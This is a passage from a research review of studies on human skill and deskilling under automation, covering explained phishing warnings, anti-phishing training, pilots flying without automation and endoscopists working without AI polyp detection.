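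Small models often invent details, so the researchers restricted what this one could write. Two of the researchers reviewed 1,000 phishing pages and listed 26 clues that a user could see, each with a template sentence. The template for spelling mistakes, for example, has blanks for the misspelt words. The model chooses up to four clues from the list, identifies the parts of the page that show them, and then fills in the blanks. About five seconds after the browser raises the alarm, the user sees a screenshot of the page with coloured boxes around the suspicious parts, next to the finished sentences.

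The team ran the system for a month on live phishing sites. Google's service flagged 7,091 of the 8,752 sites, and PhishXplain produced explanations for 6,659 of those. In a sample of 500 sites, 96% of the clues it pointed out were correct. But the 1,661 sites that Google's service didn't flag got no explanation. Users have to judge those sites alone, and they learn from PhishXplain only through sites that Google's service can catch.

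### Testing people on new pages

The user study had 150 American participants. Half saw warnings with explanations and half saw the standard warning. Both groups saw the same four phishing pages, which imitated Meta, Wells Fargo, YouTube and Adobe. After each warning, participants wrote down why they thought the page was phishing, and they could look at the warning again before answering. Then everyone judged eight new pages without warnings. Four were genuine and four were fakes of Netflix, Instagram, eBay and Bank of America.

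| Warning seen earlier | Fakes caught | Genuine pages flagged | d' (about) | c (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.3% | 34.7% | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Explained | 87.0% | 26.0% | 1.77 | −0.24 |

The last two columns apply the formulas for sensitivity and criterion to each group's combined answers. Greater suspicion can't account for the result, because it would have made people flag more genuine pages as well. The explained group flagged fewer, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.055). They also named more of the real clues in the fake pages, 7.84 on average compared with 5.45.

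However, this was near transfer, because the researchers chose test pages with the same kinds of clue that the warnings had explained. Like the fake YouTube page, the fake Netflix page in the test had a web address containing Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. On the Netflix page, 91% of the explained group and 52% of the standard group recognised the fake, the widest gap on any page. Few people know about this trick until somebody tells them, so an explanation can make a large difference. The study doesn't show how well people would handle a trick the warnings hadn't covered.

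It also compares warnings that include an explanation with standard warnings that don't. The result is what Trattner calls an Epistemic Transfer Effect, here for explained warnings relative to standard ones and measured almost immediately. Without a group that saw no warnings, it cannot show whether the standard warning taught people something, taught them nothing or made them worse.

Participants may have learned partly from the writing exercise. Someone who has to write in their own words what is wrong with a page will read the explanation closely, but nobody has to do this when a browser blocks a page at work. The standard group did the same exercise, so the exercise alone can't explain the gap between the groups, but it could have made the explanations more effective than they would be in ordinary use. Saha Roy and colleagues plan a field study over several weeks or months, which would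 show whether people learn from explanations they are free to skip.

The team also reports that explained warnings helped the least knowledgeable people most. The 16 who received them averaged 6.8 correct answers out of eight, compared with 5.0 for the 13 who received standard warnings, but these groups are small. The reported figures also imply that people in the middle band of knowledge averaged only about 4.7 with standard warnings, below the least knowledgeable group, so the questionnaire used to sort people was evidently a poor predictor of who could spot a fake.

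### Help during the test and lessons before it

*Better Together* (Berens, Schaub and colleagues, 2024) compared a tool present during a test with a lesson given before it. The 409 German participants sorted 16 emails, half of them phishing. Most of the phishing emails were genuine emails with only the link changed, so people had to examine the web address to identify them correctly.

The tool, TORPEDO, shows a link's address when the user hovers over it and highlights the part that identifies the site's owner. A green frame means the site is well known. For an unfamiliar site, the frame is grey, the link stays disabled for a few seconds, and a warning triangle appears if the software has detected a common trick. A short tutorial explains these features. The lesson, NoPhish, was a five-minute video on how to find a link's address, which part of it matters and how fraudsters disguise it.

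| Group | Tool on during the test | d' | Fakes caught | Lookalike addresses caught | Genuine emails accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain display of the address | No | 1.13 | 57% | 25% | 84% |
| Video, then plain display | No | 2.12 | 91% | 76% | 82% |
| TORPEDO without its tutorial | Yes | 1.42 | 63% | 33% | 86% |
| TORPEDO with its tutorial | Yes | 2.51 | 86% | 54% | 98% |
| Video, then TORPEDO with its tutorial | Yes | 2.92 | 97% | 92% | 97% |

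Berens and colleagues conclude that TORPEDO outperforms the video. That result can help a firm choose between them, but it doesn't show which one teaches more, because people who had watched the video worked from memory while people with TORPEDO still had its help. Users would lose some of that help without the tool. The green frame, for instance, relies on a list of popular websites, which is probably why people with the tool accepted nearly all the genuine emails. The experiment had no group that used TORPEDO for a while and then took the test without it.

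The results for lookalike addresses, such as "arnazon" for "amazon", are more encouraging for teaching. TORPEDO usually can't tell that such an address is fake, so it puts a grey frame around it and leaves the user to read it. People who had seen only the video caught 76% of these fakes, while people with the tool and its tutorial caught 54%. People who had the tool but hadn't read the tutorial did not have significantly better sensitivity than people with a plain display. Much of TORPEDO's value therefore seems to depend on the user knowing what to look for.

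The exact figures probably overstate how well the groups with help did. The team removed ten people as statistical outliers, all from the two groups that had both TORPEDO and its tutorial. Those groups scored close to the maximum, so the ten had almost certainly done badly. Participants who watched the video also had to answer three of four questions about it correctly to continue, which would have screened out inattentive people.

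A smaller experiment has the same limitation as the TORPEDO groups. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that identifies who an email claims to be from and checks whether that organisation uses the sender's address. Ten volunteers who saw the detector's explanations judged 92% of emails correctly. Ten others judged the same emails without the explanations and got 69% right, taking about 13 seconds longer per email. The explanations included the detector's verdict, so people could score well by copying it. The scoring also counted "unsure" as wrong, which penalised anyone who would have checked with the sender. There was no later test, so the 23-point difference shows only that the tool helped while people were using it.

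### Training and clicks at work

A five-minute video can nearly double people's sensitivity, but the phishing training that firms give their staff every year has much smaller effects on what people do with their ordinary mail.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, through eight months of fake phishing emails. The hospital randomly assigned everyone to one of five groups. In four groups, people who clicked on a fake link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and either general or tailored to the email they had fallen for. People in the control group saw only an error message. On average, training lowered the rate of clicking by 1.7 percentage points, as reported in heise online's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*. About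 10% of staff fell for a typical fake email, so a reduction of that size would prevent roughly one click in six.

The hospital's annual security course made no detectable difference. Staff who had completed it recently were about as likely to click as staff who had taken it many months before. This comparison was not randomised, but the course was due on each person's anniversary, so the timing had little to do with how careful they were.

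The choice of fake email affected how many staff were fooled far more than the training did. Some emails caught 1% or 2% of staff, while others caught more than 30%. A firm can therefore make its staff appear to improve by sending fakes that are easier to spot. This is a problem for studies without an untrained comparison group, such as *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which reports a large fall in susceptibility after a company began sending its staff a fake every month. The training may have worked, but later emails may also have been less convincing, or staff may have come to expect them.

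The effect at the hospital was small partly because most people received little training. They saw the training page only if they clicked on a fake, and over half of the visits ended within ten seconds. Fewer than a quarter of users completed the material. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later fake, but people who finish optional lessons may be more careful to begin with. People who completed more of the static lessons were more likely to click, which is just as hard to interpret.

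Low engagement is a weaker explanation for the results in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), because the trained employees had completed a mandatory course before the test. At this American financial technology firm, some watched video lectures and took a quiz, while others also practised on sample emails. Within the next three months, each of the 12,511 employees in the analysis received one fake phishing email. The click rate was 10.6% after the lectures, 10.4% after the lectures and exercises, and 9.8% among people with no training.

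However, only 462 of these employees were untrained. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 points fewer clicks among trained staff to about 3.5 points more, a range that includes the 1.7-point benefit at the hospital. The firm's results make a large benefit from training unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

Rozema and Davis also rated each email's difficulty on NIST's Phish Scale. An email is difficult if it has few visible clues and its story fits the recipient's work. Employees clicked on 7.0% of easy emails, 8.7% of medium ones and 15.0% of hard ones. Relative to no training, training did 9 to 10 points better on hard emails than on easy ones. This might mean training helps where people most need it. But if the emails were spread evenly, only about 170 untrained people received a hard one, and Rozema and Davis did not count the overall pattern as statistically significant.

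In the experiments with TORPEDO and PhishXplain, participants knew that their job was to find fakes, whereas people at work are trying to get through their mail. Someone who can read a web address correctly may still not look at it. This gap between skill and vigilance also makes complacency hard to measure, and a lesson on addresses doesn't necessarily close it.

Some evidence suggests that reminders work as well as instruction. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later and smaller experiment by Lain's team, found that people who received training did no better than people who received only emails warning of consequences for failing again. Hydari and colleagues also review a 2017 experiment by Jensen and colleagues, in which mindfulness training, intended to teach attention, reduced people's susceptibility to phishing more than additional rules about what to look for did. If reminders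 do work as well as instruction, an assistant could help by prompting its user to stop and look, but the benefit would depend on the prompt continuing to appear.

### How long the lessons last

Training can have substantial effects on skill for several months, but there is little evidence beyond that. *Phishing awareness and education* (Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2022) reports on students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology who took an online course of about 108 minutes, with exercises they had to pass. The students sorted emails into phishing and genuine before the course, straight after it and five months later.

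| | Before | Straight after | Five months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails caught | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Genuine emails accepted | 80% | 91% | 94% |
| d' | 1.28 | 2.66 | 2.47 |
| Lookalike addresses caught | 46% | 71% | 42% |

Students' overall sensitivity hardly fell over the five months. They caught fewer phishing emails at the end than straight after the course, but they also raised fewer false alarms. So part of the decline in detection may be a return to a stricter criterion for calling an email phishing.

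Students did not retain the skill of spotting lookalike addresses. They remembered that a web address has to belong to the right company, and still caught nearly every fake that used an unrelated address. But noticing two letters that look like a third requires close reading each time, and they had apparently stopped reading that closely, even in a quiz about phishing. One lesson can therefore teach people a rule they remember without giving them a lasting habit of checking for lookalikes.

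These results come from only 16 people. Of the 46 who started, 20 finished, but the researchers could not match four of those across the three quizzes because their codes differed. People who return after five months are likely to be the more conscientious ones. Participants judged the same screenshots in each quiz, in a different order, so some may have recognised the emails. The researchers had no comparison group that took the quizzes without the course.

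The KIT team was following up an earlier study by Reinheimer and colleagues, which had less encouraging results. It tested an instructor-led version of the course in a German public agency, using different employees at each interval so that nobody had seen the quiz before. Detection of phishing emails rose from 62% to 80% after the course and was 71% four months later. After six months, detection was no longer significantly better than before the course. Ho and colleagues review other studies in which the benefit was gone after four or five months, or in one case after one month.

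Forgetting at this rate would complicate any study of deskilling. Suppose a clerk takes the course in January, starts using an assistant the same week, and by July performs no better than before the course. The assistant may not be the cause, because employees in Reinheimer's study lost most of their gains over the same period without one. A study would therefore need a comparison group that took the same course at the same time but did not use an assistant.

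### Lessons written by AI

The obvious answer to forgetting is to teach people more often, and AI makes this cheaper. *Improving Phishing Resilience with AI-Generated Training* (Greco, Desolda and colleagues, 2025) tested lessons written by a language model, each with an example attack, advice and exercises with immediate feedback. Across two experiments, 480 people were tested on phishing and genuine emails before and after the lessons. The smaller experiment, with 80 people, tried four ways of instructing the model. All four sets of lessons improved people's performance, and according to Help Net Security's *AI might be the answer for better phishing resilience* (2025), the most notable gain was in the share of phishing emails they caught.

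The larger experiment, with 400 people, compared lessons that the model adapted to the learner's personality with general ones, and 9-minute lessons with 18-minute ones. Personalisation had no measurable advantage, while the longer lessons were modestly better. Learners' personalities predicted how satisfied they were with the lesson, but not how much they learned. People's opinions of an AI lesson are therefore a poor guide to whether it worked, as they were in the month-long study of fake news.

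Because the experiment compared lessons with one another, it doesn't show how much people would have improved just by taking the test twice. It also can't show whether the effects of AI lessons last longer than those of other kinds. But it suggests that a general lesson may be good enough, so firms wouldn't need to collect psychological profiles of their staff.

Lessons can also be tailored to the attacks that a particular user receives. Qu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing*, describe CyberGLA, which scans a user's email and has an AI coach choose lessons to match whatever it flags. Someone who keeps receiving urgent payment requests would get a lesson on how fraudsters use urgency. *TrainShield* (2026) describes a similar idea for web browsing, in which a language model writes a lesson and quiz when a user opens a phishing page. Systems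 like these would let users practice on some of the attacks that a filter would otherwise hide from them.

The evidence for CyberGLA is preliminary. In a pilot with 51 students, those who used it for 30 minutes averaged 93% on a phishing quiz, compared with 85% for those who used a commercial training product and 82% for those with no training. The quiz had 25 multiple-choice questions and came straight after the training, so students may have learned the right answers without getting better at noticing a fake in a crowded inbox. Each group also had only 15 to 18 students. The pilot didn't compare lessons matched to a person's own mail with the same lessons in a fixed order, so it's unclear whether the matching helped.

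Attackers can also personalise their messages. In a field experiment described by BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, 7,741 people who had already had security training received phishing emails written by humans or by AI, some general and some personalised. The personalised AI emails got 2.4 times as many clicks as general ones and cost about three cents each. Lessons that teach people to look for clumsy wording or an irrelevant story will be of little use against such emails. A habit of checking the sender's address or phoning the supplier should work better, because it doesn't depend on how well the fraudster writes.

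### Inoculation against manipulation

Manipulation without a false address or suspicious link needs a different kind of lesson. Inoculation teaches people to resist manipulation by showing them its techniques in weakened form beforehand. A typical lesson warns people that someone may try to mislead them, gives a harmless example of a trick, such as a false choice between two options, and explains how the trick works. Some lessons are games in which the player uses the tricks on an imaginary audience. The AI Watchdog briefing that asked people to write a manipulative message was a lesson of this kind.

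Researchers have disagreed about whether inoculation helps people tell reliable news from unreliable news or only makes them more suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) used signal detection theory to reanalyse experiments with inoculation games. They found that players became more likely to call any news item false, but no better at telling true news from false. Simchon and colleagues (2025) later used the same theory in a meta-analysis of a much larger set of experiments, and found that inoculation does improve people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news. However, the average improvement in this field is small, and most studies measure it soon after the lesson.

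The benefit fades, much as it does with phishing. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed more than 11,000 people in five experiments and found that written and video lessons could still have an effect after a month, while the effect of games faded sooner. Short booster lessons that reminded people of the original made the effect last longer. This suggests that forgetting is a large part of the problem, and that an assistant might provide a similar boost by occasionally naming a familiar trick. But these experiments tested lessons people were asked to study, and a user in the middle of a task may pay much less attention to a label.

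### How much skill there is to lose

People's judgement is often poor even before an assistant could erode it. In the TORPEDO experiment, people with a plain display caught 25% of the lookalike addresses and wrongly flagged 16% of genuine emails. When the address appeared only at the bottom of the screen, people caught 20% and wrongly flagged 18%. Both results are hardly better than guessing, so an assistant could do little to weaken people's ability to spot this trick.

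Trained people have more skill to lose. Suppose an untrained clerk has a sensitivity (d') of 1.1, about the level of the German participants with a plain display, and a trained clerk has a d' of 2.5. If both have a criterion of 0, the untrained clerk misses 29% of fakes and the trained one 11%. If the untrained clerk lost a quarter of their sensitivity, they would miss about 34%. A trained clerk who fell to the untrained level would miss 29%, more than two and a half times as many as before. So a study of ordinary users could find almost no deskilling even if assistants were substantially weakening the skills of the few people in a firm who are good at detecting fakes.

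The same findings limit what assistants can teach by accident. The instructor-led course in Reinheimer's study taught a skill that faded within about half a year, and the hospital's staff mostly closed their training pages within seconds. A few sentences on a blocked page are unlikely to do better if people see them rarely and don't have to read them. Explained warnings have the advantage over a course that they can recur for as long as people use the assistant, each time with a new example. Whether that is enough to maintain a skill depends on how often people see the warnings and whether they read them. The PhishXplain study controlled both by showing people four warnings in a row and asking for a written answer to each.

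## Pilots and endoscopists working without the automation

Since most email users have little skill to lose, deskilling should be easier to find in experts who use automation for part of their work. Airline pilots leave most of the flying to computers, and some endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, now use AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Researchers have tested both groups with the automation off.

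### Why taking over is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation removes the practice people need to take over from it. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants that run continuous processes. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and step in when it fails, but watching gives the operator no practice at running the plant.

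An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long time only watching, the expert may perform like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or their own clumsy control. Operators also take over mostly when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

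Knowledge suffers too, because people best recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Automation therefore risked keeping younger operators from learning the skills as well as deskilling the older ones.

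Even a fully skilled operator can take over badly. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to step in doesn't have that feel. Similarly, a clerk whose filter fails may know how to check an invoice but not which frauds are circulating that month.

Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or to train them on simulators. She argued that the most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators get the least practice. She drew on scattered studies of process control but did not measure how much skill operators had lost.

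### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a NASA flight simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of that time in aircraft with a navigation computer.

To test manual flying skills, the researchers varied how much help the pilots had. With full automation, the autopilot flew the aircraft. With less, pilots moved the controls themselves but could follow the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. With the least, they had neither and worked from the basic instruments. All 16 had trained to fly this way, but only two said they ever practised it at work.

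The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. While approaching the airport area on basic instruments, they left their course once in 48 opportunities and missed 7 of 48 speed targets and 5 of 48 altitude targets. With the autopilot on, the figures were 0, 4 and 1, and the differences were not statistically significant. The worst results came in the busy minutes after the pilots abandoned a landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' hand-flying skills as rusty but largely intact.

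The researchers then took away the navigation computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft on a map and sets up each leg of the flight. The pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and charts instead. They had all trained in this too, but none still practised it.

| Task without the navigation computer | Pilots who made a significant error (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 |
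| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Nearly all remembered how to work the radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next.

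For the last test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, and then made instruments fail. In one failure the pilot's own altimeter lagged, and in another the heading indicator was wrong, while other instruments in the cockpit still gave correct readings. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong. Pilots remarked that something was amiss in 47 of the 48 cases. But five pilots never compared the faulty altimeter with another one, much as a clerk might say that an invoice looked odd and then pay it without calling the supplier. All five strayed from their altitude, as did seven of those who had compared. With the false airspeed, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

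Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots are prone to forgetting navigation and diagnosis skills, but they had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had kept navigating by beacon. An older experiment they describe provides better evidence of a decline. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand skills declined little, but their memory for procedures deteriorated significantly. However, these pilots had stopped flying, whereas a pilot with a navigation computer can still follow the route and check the computer's work.

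Many pilots apparently don't keep following what the navigation computer is doing. Casner and colleagues asked 16 pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. With the computer on, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 5% when it was off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suspect that pilots who stop following the computer gradually lose the ability to do its job. But with so few pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.83. It also doesn't show that the pilots had lost any skill, because inattentive pilots would make more mistakes during the study even with their skills intact.

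Some of the errors may also have happened only because the pilots lacked help. They no longer had their map, they were mostly at an airport they had never flown to, and the researchers had told the copilot not to volunteer advice. The split between hand skills and thinking skills still matters for detecting manipulation, because spotting a fake invoice means remembering what to check and noticing what doesn't fit, which is closer to navigating than to steering.

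The third failure resembles a real accident. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* applies Bainbridge's argument to Air France flight 447, which stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed readings became faulty and the automatic system handed control to the crew. The paper treats the crash as a case of skill degradation. But the accident report it quotes found that the pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, and they couldn't lose a skill they had never learned. That part of the case fits Bainbridge's worry about later generations better than it fits skill degradation.

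Aviation has since adopted something like Bainbridge's remedy. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the US Federal Aviation Administration has repeatedly told airlines that pilots must keep up their manual flying. But practice has to cover the right things. In the simulator, pilots who said their refresher training included puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults. A phishing course built around last year's emails could have the same weakness.

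### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of this skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp (the general word for such growths).

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced this software at the end of 2021. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies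 and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

Before they had the AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

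Lowered vigilance is a more plausible explanation than skill lost through disuse, because these doctors did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period without AI. That is far more unaided practice than the short period in each shift that Bainbridge suggested. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less with the AI on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI to mark a polyp may search less actively when it is off.

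van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, offer a kinder explanation, "skill reallocation". Doctors with a reliable detector may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. If so, something else should have improved. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after), and the study had no record of how long doctors spent on inspection.

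The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, soon after the AI arrived, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled between the two periods. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The adjustment covers both, though it divides age only into under 60 and over. It could do little to account for the reasons for the examination, which were unknown for 37% of patients.

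The results on AI days give more reason to suspect such a change. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors to about 34%. Either they had become so much less careful that the AI could not make up for it, or the new patients had fewer adenomas to find. The study had no centres without AI for comparison.

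The fall was also uneven, with detection dropping by 12.1 percentage points at the centre that had started highest, at 39.7%, and by less than a point at the one that had started lowest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain why the best centre fell furthest, but detection fell at all four centres, so it would explain the overall fall only if the whole group's detection rate had been unusually high that autumn. In a reply to van de Sande and others, the researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating.

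### Norwegian endoscopists after the AI was gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The team counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

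| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counts as detection | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, later | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, later against before | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

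Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but experienced doctors did not. Once they no longer had it, neither group's detection differed significantly from what it had been before.

Most of the rise from 31.9% to 36.3% among the inexperienced doctors comes from a change in who did the colonoscopies rather than from learning. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, while those with higher rates did many more. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. The odds ratio, which takes account of this change, is close to 1.

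### Why the results differ

The most interesting difference is that the doctors in Poland alternated between days with AI and days without it, while those in Norway had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would fit complacency, which also receded at least partly in the cockpit simulations when people took back control. If the loss lasted only a few weeks, averaging over the whole Norwegian phase without AI would have diluted it. Comparing the first weeks without AI with later ones would test this explanation.

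The experienced Norwegians may also have relied little on the AI, and a doctor who pays little attention to its boxes has no reason to search less carefully when they disappear. The AI made no detectable difference to their results while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have been reluctant to use it effectively. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

The two studies also used different measures, and only the Polish one includes tiny adenomas, which are easy to miss. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so the drop in their detection may have been mostly in small growths, and the Norwegian study could not have detected a drop of that kind. The Norwegian measure also relies on the doctor's own estimate of a polyp's size, whereas a laboratory has to confirm an adenoma.

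Both measures count only successful detections, so neither separates sensitivity from the response criterion. The Polish doctors may just have become less willing to remove doubtful-looking spots. To check this, researchers would also have to report how much harmless tissue the doctors removed.

Differences between patients also complicate the Norwegian result. The inexperienced doctors' patients were older in the last phase than in the first (a median age of 61 against 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15% against 26%). In this study, polyps were more common in older patients and less common in those with bowel disease. There was therefore probably more to find in the last phase, so an unchanged detection rate could hide a decline. The odds ratios in the table are not adjusted for these differences. These doctors had also gained about 17 months' experience between the two phases,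 which could hide a decline too. The mix of patients changed much less for the experienced doctors, so their result is easier to trust.

Finally, the Norwegian study was too small to rule out a moderate loss, which is easier to see when the odds ratios are converted to detection rates. The experienced doctors started at 28.3%, which is odds of 0.283 ÷ 0.717, or 0.395. Multiplying by 0.76, the lower end of the interval for their odds ratio, gives odds of 0.300, or a rate of 23.1%. The data are therefore consistent with a loss of about 5 points, or roughly 50 patients in every 1,000 whose polyps the doctor would previously have found. For the inexperienced doctors, the same calculation gives a fall from 31.9% to 27.0%, also about 5 points. The upper ends of the intervals correspond to gains of between 2 and 7 points.

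Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group, which they calculated would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. By the standard formula, an 80% chance requires nearly 1,400, and 688 gives only about 50%. The inexperienced group did 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study would more likely than not have missed a true loss of 5 percentage points in that group. The experienced doctors did over 1,000 in each phase, which gave about a 75% chance of detecting such a loss.

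The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, because a loss of 2 to 5 points among experienced doctors would fit both. The difference between their odds ratios, 0.69 and 0.93, could also be due to chance (p is about 0.07 if we treat the two measures as equivalent).

### Other studies of colonoscopy

A Japanese study weakens the idea that alternating between working with and without AI lowers detection. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023 at a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. However, growing experience over the three years could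 have masked some loss, and the study did not assign patients at random.

A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Alternatively, sicker patients may have gone to the rooms without AI more often, and the matching of patients may not have corrected for this. Even if the letter's criticism is right, it concerns what AI does while it is on, so it doesn't overturn the finding about unaided work.

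The largest recent trial lacked the data to test unaided skill. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' facilities, 42 of which received AI and 97 of which did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI was available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% elsewhere. About three-quarters of the doctors surveyed said they used the AI in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, so they probably did some without it, but the researchers had no record of which ones. Jason Dominitz, the study's first author, still considers deskilling an open question.

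Less is known about doctors who learn with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI had better results in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but it compared only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI improves trainees' adenoma detection while they are using it. It names their performance without AI after training as the priority for research.

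Other reviewers are similarly cautious. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) grades the Polish result as a signal that needs confirming, a category for findings from single studies or designs open to confounding. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the research on deskilling inconsistent.

### How far polyps resemble phishing

An endoscopist who returns to unaided work after a year with AI faces the same kinds of polyp as before, so what they knew still applies. Fraudsters change their methods as people learn to recognise them, so a clerk who returns to unfiltered mail after a year may remember everything and still fall for tricks that never reached the inbox. Colonoscopy studies can't reveal this failure to learn, so in this respect they probably understate the risk.

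Most email users, however, have less skill to lose than pilots or endoscopists. The Polish doctors had practised for decades, and a 747 pilot trains for years and takes regular tests, while most email users have had a short course at best. The closest equivalent to the endoscopist is a security analyst who examines suspicious messages all day, so the medical findings apply more to analysts than to ordinary staff.

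Endoscopists also keep getting practice at recognising growths when they use AI, unlike a clerk whose filter blocks fakes. They still steer the camera and see the whole video, including growths the software fails to mark, while the clerk never sees what the filter blocks. Adenomas are also common. Endoscopists found them in more than a fifth of the Polish patients even at the lower detection rate, whereas a clerk with a good filter may go months without seeing a fake.

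The endoscopist and the clerk also get feedback on opposite mistakes. An endoscopist who removes harmless tissue learns of the error from the laboratory report, but a missed adenoma may go unnoticed for years, until it has become a cancer that another doctor finds. The clerk usually finds out about a miss within weeks but may never find out about a false alarm. Clinics can partly make up for the endoscopist's lack of feedback on misses by tracking each doctor's detection rate, since a rate well below that of colleagues with similar patients suggests missed adenomas. Employers rarely have such a figure for staff who read email, because nobody knows how many of the messages they accepted were fake.

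## Randomised trials of AI help in mathematics, reading and programming

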